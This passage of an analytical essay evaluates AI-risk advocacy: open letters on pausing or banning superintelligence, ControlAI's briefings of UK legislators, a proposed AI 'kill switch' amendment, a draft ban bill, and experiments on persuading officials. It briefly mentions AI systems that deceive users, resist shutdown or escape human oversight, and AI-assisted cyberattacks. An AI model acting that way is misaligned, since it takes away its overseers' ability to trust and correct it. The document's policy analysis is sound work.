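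Of the four, only the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked companies to act immediately. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. It also called for seven longer-term measures, including new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and ways to trace AI-generated content.

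The main demand was precise enough for anyone to check whether it was met. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing. The Future of Life Institute cited a different success, saying that the UN agency UNESCO had used the letter to press governments to act on its AI ethics principles, which it had adopted in 2021. The letter gave UNESCO an occasion to promote existing principles, which is roughly how Kingdon would expect a letter to help.

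The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but called for no specific action. Competitors Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei could all sign it, as could Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several Chinese scientists. But its vagueness makes it nearly impossible to tell whether a signer has kept to it.

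The superintelligence statement is almost as short but demands much more, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. Its organisers found a broad range of other signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. Eleven months later the institute put Bannon on stage at the Pro-Human Assembly. His signature may have made that invitation easier to offer and to accept.

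The two bills are weaker evidence of the statement's influence than they look. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti listed the statement as a sign of political momentum, followed by the British bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 and the Sanders–Casar proposal. He also wrote there that Coxon's warning had woken lawmakers up. That warning, the Hugging Face break-in and direct lobbying by Miotti's own group all happened closer to the bills than the statement did.

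### Stronger words or more names

An organiser who makes a text stronger usually loses signers. Signature totals can't show this, because anyone could sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of a few companies. One person's choices are more informative. Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence and *Pacing the Frontier*, which both left Anthropic free to continue as before, but he didn't sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement.

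Nate Soares of MIRI went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause and found it too soft. He objected to opening with the claim that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", arguing that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by praising the commute. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because the public would think of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in while some signers meant machines that replace humanity. He wanted the signers to write that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control.

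Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but still preferred the published wording. He thought that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop", and that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and right. He considered two of the drafters' choices clever. They used "pace", a newer word with less history than "pause" or "shutdown", and they asked for preparations to slow down instead of an actual slowdown, so an employee who thought it was too early to act could still sign. He judged that any stronger text would have lost signers, but nobody tested this by circulating one.

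Who is right depends on what the letter is for. Soft wording helps if the goal is to reveal how many insiders want a way to slow AI, because some of them wouldn't sign a stronger letter. But if the goal is to show officials how dangerous insiders think AI is, soft wording hurts, because an official could read "emerging risks" and "security measures" and conclude that ordinary precautions are enough. A letter also can't create common knowledge of anything more specific than its text. This one made it common knowledge that more than a thousand employees want the option to slow down, but it doesn't show how many of them would use it this year.

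### Signers who read the same text differently

*Pacing the Frontier* is worded broadly enough that people who disagree about stopping AI development signed it, as their comments show. Three of the commenters work at OpenAI. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A third, who posts as "viemccoy", opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

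The letter's signers could all sign it honestly because it calls only for tools. The superintelligence statement has a more serious problem, because its signers disagree about what it calls for. Hardin quoted Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signer described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

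The text supports the second reading better. It asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. On Russell's reading, a company could perhaps satisfy a regulator with good evidence. Under the actual text, it would also have to convince the public and most scientists, who currently can't agree on whether AI should go faster or slower. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition has been met. The institute repeated both conditions in its March 2026 principles, which The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) summarised.

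The Future of Life Institute had answered a similar complaint in 2023 by saying that full consensus is impossible and that signers needn't agree with every word. That's a fair defence of a letter that draws attention to a problem. It's weaker when a legislator counts the signatures as support for a particular bill, because a signer who shares Russell's reading might oppose that bill.

### Famous names

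Journalists tend to report who signed a letter before they report what it asks for. Kahn's (2023) headline for the pause letter, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, began with its two best-known signers. Castanet did the same for the superintelligence statement in *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Neither Prince Harry nor the musician will.i.am, who also signed, is an authority on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

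The objection is fair where a celebrity's name is used in place of evidence, but only one of the statement's two conditions is scientific. The other is public support, and an actor's opinion counts towards that as much as anyone else's. The organisers also chose some signatories for the audiences they could reach. According to Castanet, they included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's supporters. That is a sensible use of famous names, although it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

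A poll is better evidence of public support than any list of celebrities, provided people report it accurately. In the poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who had no opinion or wanted only light regulation.

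The names on a letter can also protect an official who acts on it. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, wrote that policymakers know they can't tell which issues are important, so credible public signals make it easier for them to defend a wider range of actions. If this one person's impression is right, the most useful names are those an official can cite to a sceptical colleague, such as a retired admiral or a company's chief scientist.

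### Signing and carrying on

Critics told Popular Science in 2023 that the statement on extinction was "self-serving hype". The executives who signed it went on building more powerful models, which gave the critics some support. Coxon made a different accusation when he resigned, and International Business Times quoted him as saying that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If so, the gap Hendrycks wanted to close was still open three years after the heads of both companies Coxon had worked for signed the statement.

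Signers usually defend themselves by saying that no company can risk slowing down alone. Whether a letter can help with that depends on what the companies want. One possibility is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. In that case, learning that its rivals would also prefer a general slowdown wouldn't change a company's decision, because it would still gain by racing while they slowed down.

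In an assurance game, by contrast, each company would willingly slow down if it were sure the others would. Common knowledge might then be enough to get them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute seemed to assume something like this in 2023, when it wrote that the companies would probably like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* was more cautious and asked for technical and governance tools. Tools that let rivals check on one another are useful in either game.

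The companies gave up little by endorsing that letter. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported in June that OpenAI wanted an international body that could coordinate a slowdown, a week after Anthropic had raised similar concerns. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the letter appeared days after the same companies had championed openness. Anthropic was an exception because it had not signed that summer's letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Companies can't recall such models once they release them, so promising openness is hard to reconcile with wanting to control the pace of development.

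Some conduct did change over the following months. By early December OpenAI had admitted evaluators in some form and proposed tracking AI progress by how well its basic models predict text, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. Anthropic also took voluntary steps, and Amodei wrote an essay setting out what he wanted from legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei's position is consistent with the letter he signed, partly because the letter committed him to so little.

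Another of Mowshowitz's readers thought the employees had written to the wrong people, and argued that letters from staff work when they put pressure on management. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. The reader compared *Pacing the Frontier* to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition about the use of the atomic bomb, but President Truman never saw it.

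The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had better access, since their employers can reach the White House. But they made no threat, and the US government would lose much less than OpenAI or Anthropic would if the signers resigned. Mowshowitz urged them to keep organising while they could, because he expects employees of AI companies to lose their leverage over time.

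## Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, also collects signatures, but it usually asks for them in person. Its staff contact members of Britain's legislatures, explain why they think superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and ask each member to sign a short statement. They then encourage signatories to speak in public and to propose amendments and bills. ControlAI has published figures for most of these steps, so its progress up the outcome ladder is easier to follow than most campaigns'.

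### What the legislators sign

Legislators who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* endorse three claims:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI helps growth, science and medicine, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The UK can have the benefits and limit the risks if it keeps its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

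Labour had made the promise, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. The MP Alex Sobel, who later introduced the British bill to ban superintelligence, complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government still had not brought forward a bill after more than a year in office.

The statement is milder than some descriptions of it. A signatory only has to accept that prominent people have warned about the risk of extinction, which is true, though supporters of the campaign say that signatories recognise the risk itself. The statement makes a much bolder claim about security, but it doesn't call for a ban. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, explains that the organisation set out to raise awareness first and made the case for a prohibition as legislators came to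 understand the issue.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the MPs and parliamentary staff who first saw the draft all told her nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". At times she thought they were right. She kept the word because it reflected how leading experts described the risk, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She now asks how many people have given her the same advice, and wants to hear it from many more of them before changing a central message than a minor one.

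The advice was wrong. The word may still have put some people off, though the statement softens it by attributing the warning to Nobel Prize winners. To find out how much the word reduced support, if at all, ControlAI would have to show similar legislators a version of the statement without it.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. Miotti, posting on the forum LessWrong as Andrea (2026), says it started by cold-contacting all UK lawmakers. Usually two of the group's staff met with each lawmaker who agreed. British legislators often have only two to five staff and have to know about everything from local buses to national security, so García Martínez doesn't expect them to read technical papers. She says many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to.

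García Martínez had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to need different approaches, but found that party mattered less than whether someone had studied computer science, had worked on a problem like climate change or had a child in the technology industry. She gives everyone the same message, partly because a legislator who noticed a difference would stop trusting her. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do, since going home "very aware" would fix nothing. She now brings up next steps earlier in the meeting. An easy one is signing the statement, which is public but takes very little work.

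The fullest figures come from an evaluation that a user named lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords), and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff over the period, and about three of them worked on this. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting.

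That is a high rate, but it covers only people who agreed to meet, and they were probably already more worried about AI than their colleagues. If ControlAI wrote to every legislator in the country, it contacted roughly 1,700 people, and only about one in ten met its staff. Persuading half of a random group would be far more impressive, but ControlAI would have to assign briefings at random to find out whether it can do that.

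The meetings don't seem to account for all the signatures either. If all 160 had been first briefings of people who had not yet signed, a conversion rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, 47 short of the total. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting, and lgonza's conversion rate excludes them. There were slightly more than 160 meetings, so the gap may be smaller, but perhaps a third of the signatories did not need a briefing to persuade them.

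ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to politicians. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to between five and ten signatures, according to the evaluation. That is at best one signature per thousand emails, compared with about one for every two briefings. But the emails cost ControlAI very little, and they may make an MP more willing to accept a meeting.

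### How the pace compares with other campaigns

ControlAI's accounts differ on when the campaign began. García Martínez says she and her colleagues began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and did so systematically from November. ControlAI's page on its British work gives November, while Miotti's post and the evaluation give December.

The campaign's speed depends heavily on the start date. lgonza and the co-author count sixteen months to 5 May 2026, which gives 94 signatures a year. Counting from 1 December gives seventeen months and 88 signatures a year. Counting from the start of November lowers the rate to 83, and counting from the start of September lowers it to 75. The September figure seems fairest, because García Martínez describes winning the first supporters as the hardest part, and leaving out those months would make the campaign look faster.

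The evaluation also says ControlAI had signed up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which looks too high. The House of Commons has 650 seats and the House of Lords has had roughly 800 members in recent years, so the 93 Westminster signatories make up about 6.4% of the two houses. Since 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, lgonza and the co-author appear to have divided all 125 signatories, including the 32 from the devolved legislatures, by the membership of Westminster alone. Adding the 279 devolved seats to the total gives about 7%.

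To judge whether this was fast, they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns.

| Campaign | Endorsements | Period | What endorsers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators, 93 at Westminster | 16 to 20 months | Signed a statement calling for AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on the EU |
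| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a group with broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | About 3 years | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
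| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Made a voting pledge |

The last two campaigns did not recruit members of any parliament, so they are little evidence of how quickly a campaign can do so. Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network counted members of a group, and joining a group is a much weaker commitment than supporting a policy.

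Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI, since it is also a small organisation that asks legislators to back a specific position. It gained about 45 supporters a year, all at Westminster, where ControlAI gained 56 to 70 a year. But Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament. Per person, it recruited 22 to 45 Westminster supporters a year, while ControlAI recruited 19 to 23, or up to 31 including members of the devolved legislatures. This is hard to reconcile with the evaluation's claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

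Two other campaigns recruited MPs faster than ControlAI, which had about 47 after at least sixteen months. The People's Pledge signed up 87 in about a year, and the Big Ask averaged nearly 120 a year. Both had help that ControlAI lacked. Boris Johnson backed the People's Pledge within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. For the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth mobilised about 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

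lgonza and the co-author give ControlAI credit for starting with an issue that hardly any legislator had discussed. They have a point, because García Martínez had to explain the problem before she could ask for anything. But a new issue also has some advantages. The parties had not yet taken firm positions on superintelligence, so an MP who signed was unlikely to be defying party leaders or angering voters. An MP who backed the People's Pledge was taking a side in one of the most divisive arguments in British politics.

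They also rate ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, and their example of that level is publicly backing specific legislation. ControlAI's statement calls for regulation without naming a bill, so by that definition Zero Hour asked legislators for more commitment than ControlAI did.

Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. They disclose all this, invite criticism, and publish the figures that let readers check their claims. But counts of signatures and staff are not enough to support their conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options available, because that also depends on what the signatures achieve.

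### Did support start to spread by itself?

García Martínez describes three stages in the campaign's growth. The first ten supporters came slowly because each took a risk by going first. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as she and her colleagues held more briefings. After that, growth sped up as supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs joined more readily once people they trusted had done so. Granovetter's threshold model would predict this pattern.

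The published totals offer limited support for this. García Martínez doesn't say when the campaign passed 40 or 50 supporters, and the earliest dated total is just over 100, in December 2025. The campaign was then 12 to 15 months old, so it had gained an average of seven or eight supporters a month. Over the next five months it gained about five a month. On 30 July 2026, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, as did Sobel in an article that month.

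Rounding in the totals could hide some growth, and ControlAI had shifted some of its attention to legislation. It may also have been running out of receptive people. But if support had been spreading by itself, it should not have slowed while more than nine in ten members at Westminster had yet to sign. If there was a surge, it probably happened in the second half of 2025 and ended within months.

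ControlAI had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025, six to eight months after it began, and took about nine more months to reach 140. That pace isn't evidence that meetings became much easier to arrange. But García Martínez's team may have had no time for more meetings, even if they had become easier to arrange.

She names two outside causes herself. People had begun using AI tools to make sexualised fake images on a large scale, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate, and AI was improving so quickly that the subject no longer seemed remote. In addition, ControlAI's email campaign grew mainly in the second half of 2025, when the surge would have happened.

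ControlAI could tell these explanations apart if it published the date of each signature and who had introduced the signatory. If colleagues were persuading one another, new signatures should cluster in the parties and committees of earlier signatories. If the news was responsible, signatures should rise after each scandal, even among legislators with no link to earlier signatories.

### From signatures to debates

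Signatories began publicly arguing for a ban in late 2025. In a December article for LabourList, Sobel called for a law against pursuing superintelligence and a regulator to enforce it. On 10 December, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they don't vote on laws. One speech covered both the medical benefits of AI and a cyberattack that an AI system had carried out with very little human help (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

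The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. On 8 January, one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in the UK and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These demands are close to ControlAI's own programme. On 3 February, Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who had signed the statement, asked ministers when they expected superintelligence and how it would affect the country.

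These debates are some of the better evidence that the campaign had an effect, since people who had signed its statement raised its subject in Parliament. But they might have done so anyway. Tim Clement-Jones, for example, a Liberal Democrat peer on ControlAI's list, had chaired a Lords committee on AI years before the campaign started.

The government's answers changed little. In November 2025 it wrote that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In reply to Berger, the minister Lord Leong said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records his promise to legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed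 to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The campaign had secured a formal debate but no commitment on superintelligence.

### A power to switch AI off

On 18 March 2026 Sobel and other MPs tabled New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would allow a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

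Data-centre operators would have to install equipment to carry out such an order and practise using it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They could challenge an order in the High Court, and would have to add protections before restarting. The minister would have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause could be the first to define superintelligence in law, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

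Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru supported NC12. The evaluation describes its tabling as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic risk from AI, but adds in the same sentence that the House had not yet considered the amendment. Any MP can table an amendment, so tabling NC12 shows only that a few members wanted those powers.

By September the bill was in the Lords, still without an emergency shutdown power. Clement-Jones tabled his own version because, he said, the government had no clear legal power to order a shutdown. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he described the power as a last resort for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

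The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the government argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to AI models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the power would prevent superintelligence, because the most advanced models are American and Chinese, but it's a weaker reply to Clement-Jones. He wanted to stop a system that was already causing damage, and a minister could do that if the system was running in a British data centre. Peers can defeat the government on an amendment, but the government's majority in the Commons can then remove the amendment.

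### A bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI also wrote the first British bill to ban superintelligence. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law. The day before, Stuart Russell had told a small audience in Westminster, including some MPs, that there was a serious chance of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, according to a Turkish press account, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*.

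The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. According to a law firm's summary, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek an international agreement on a worldwide ban.

The bill would class an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously harm the security of the UK because it was able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Like part of the Sanders–Casar definition, this could cover a narrow hacking program that could get round the authorities, but it might not cover a brilliant and obedient scientific system. Courts would probably find this easier to apply than a comparison with human intelligence, but a developer needs to know before training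 a model whether it will be illegal. That is presumably why the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes as resources or inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence. Much of the bill's effect would depend on what the government counted as a precursor.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter demanded much more than the statement that 93 Westminster members had signed by May, yet it had at least three-quarters as many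 names. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger wording drives most signatories away. But legislators signed the letter in the same week as Coxon's resignation, and weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, so ControlAI might have struggled to get those names in the spring.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. It was "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills like Sobel's wait behind other members' bills on Fridays, and a single MP can usually block one that has run out of time for debate. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without the government's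 backing, and MPs often use such bills to put pressure on ministers.

### Who else talks to ministers

ControlAI spends most of its time with legislators who have no government post, whereas AI companies talk to ministers. In official records of ministers' meetings between October 2024 and December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, accounted for 314 of the industry meetings, or nearly five a week.

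They also report that industry voices at the department outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, and that Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. These numbers aren't quite consistent, since 28 meetings at that ratio would imply about 244 industry meetings rather than 314. They may have counted voices and meetings differently, but the imbalance is very large on either count.

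The 530 meetings are not directly comparable with ControlAI's 160, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge. Ordinary MPs, unlike ministers, do not publish their meetings, so nobody knows how often companies also met MPs. Many of the ministerial meetings were probably about investment, data centres or public services, with no mention of superintelligence. But ministers decide whether a bill gets government support, and ControlAI had very little access to them. Companies can meet ministers in their offices to discuss the answers to questions that ControlAI's supporters ask in Parliament.

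By the end of November 2026, Burnham sounded much more worried. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" between governments, based on four guardrails: people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. None of the guardrails is a ban on superintelligence. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

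The campaign can claim some credit for this. The September letter and Sobel's July article had both asked for AI to be part of the G20 presidency, and Burnham chose that venue. But The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the prime minister gave other reasons. He quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which found that AI systems that improve themselves without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". He mentioned evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry a few days earlier, and he had just spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, but Burnham only took office in July.

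His government also has yet to settle on a policy. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. If ministers disagree, backbenchers who already know the subject could have more influence than usual when the government drafts a bill.

### Canada and the United States

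In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti says the group's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. He testified, along with a colleague, Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the researcher David Krueger. His claim is plausible, given how many of ControlAI's allies spoke, but an account from a committee member or clerk of who proposed the hearings and the witnesses would be better evidence. The hearings are also weak evidence of whether Canadian legislators agree with the campaigners for a ban who featured so heavily in them.

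ControlAI's American team was about as small, equivalent to 1.2 full-time staff. In roughly nine months they met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti says ControlAI shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. According to Mynet, the group also advised on the Sanders–Casar bill. That bill's pause on advanced AI goes further than Miotti's draft, which would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break the bill's restrictions.

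Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Senate and House versions were both still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters would have to reintroduce both in the new Congress before Democratic committee chairs could give them a hearing. Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

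## What experiments on officials show

ControlAI's conversion rate of nearly half reflects both the effect of its briefings and the interest that led politicians to accept a meeting. Lobbyists make this problem worse by spending time on people who are likely to say yes. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) points out a similar problem inside legislatures, where party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of information through observation alone.

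Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which officials hear a message. The two groups should then be alike in everything else, so any later difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the message. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a digest of such studies for campaigners, recommends control groups for this reason but warns that they work only for narrow tactical questions.

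Experiments on legislators are difficult because legislatures have so few members. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 10% to 15%, a researcher comparing two groups needs about 680 legislators in each, which is nearly every member of both houses at Westminster. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by emailing every legislator in a country or by testing several bills on each person.

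### Stories and facts about AI

In one of the largest experiments, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. They wrote six versions of the email, combining three kinds of content with two framings. Some offices got a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and others got neutral expert information with fact sheets. The control group got only the think tank's background and a link to its website. The framing stressed either ethical and social effects or economic and technological competition.

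The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended that December's webinar for legislators. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

Those are relative increases, and the study's abstract doesn't give the share of control offices that engaged. The practical effect depends heavily on that share. Multiplying it by the relative increase gives the rise in percentage points, and each point is ten extra offices per thousand. The base rates below are illustrations, not results:

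| If this share of control offices engaged | Extra offices per thousand, expert information | Extra offices per thousand, stories |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 7 |
| 5% | 14 | 17 |
| 20% | 56 | 68 |

At the 5% base rate, a campaigner who emailed a thousand offices would engage 14 more of them by adding a fact sheet, or 17 more by adding a story. If the researchers split the offices evenly, about 2,400 received each kind of content, so stories engaged about seven more offices than fact sheets did. Chance could easily produce that difference, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information.

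The two frames also did equally well regardless of the legislator's party. This suggests that campaigners worried about starting a race can get a legislator's attention without talking about China. But the ethical emails were about harms like false arrest, so the experiment doesn't show whether emails about extinction would have worked as well.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff called the stories "persuasive", which goes further than their data. A click shows that somebody in the office, quite possibly an assistant, wanted to see more. It doesn't show what that person thought afterwards, and nobody measured votes. The control email was also rather dull, so part of the increase may just mean that people would rather click on a story or a fact sheet than visit an organisation's website.

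Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. In an earlier online experiment with 496 participants, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) tested messages about neighbourhoods without healthy food shops. A map of the problem seemed to have an effect only when it came with a story about an individual. The advice to "tell stories" is therefore too simple, and a campaigner would need to test each story with the policy it is meant to support.

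The date of the AI experiment also matters, because it took place a year before ChatGPT and legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Few can be as new to the subject today, when state legislators introduce AI bills by the thousand, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Well-staffed legislatures also engaged more, although they probably needed the emails least.

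### Fifteen minutes on four bills

Adam Zelizer wanted to know whether information changes what legislators do in public. As a graduate student, he persuaded a Southern state legislature to let him work as an unpaid intern for its veterans' caucus. In the Niskanen Center podcast interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he says he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators in 2015. For each legislator, he picked four of the bills at random, handed over about a page of research and talked for around 15 minutes.

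In this design, each legislator serves as their own comparison. If legislators are more likely to cosponsor the bills they heard about than the bills they didn't, their general enthusiasm for veterans can't be the reason. The design also yields about 1,200 legislator-bill pairs from 75 legislators.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) found that briefing legislators on a bill increased cosponsorship, the public adding of their names to the bill, by 60%. The base rate was just under 10%, so the increase was about 5 percentage points, or one new cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill, which Zelizer calls a modest effect.

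One of the 16 bills had a drafting flaw, and his briefing on it was critical. Legislators who heard that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is good evidence that they were responding to what he told them, because a mere reminder of the bill should not have reduced their support.

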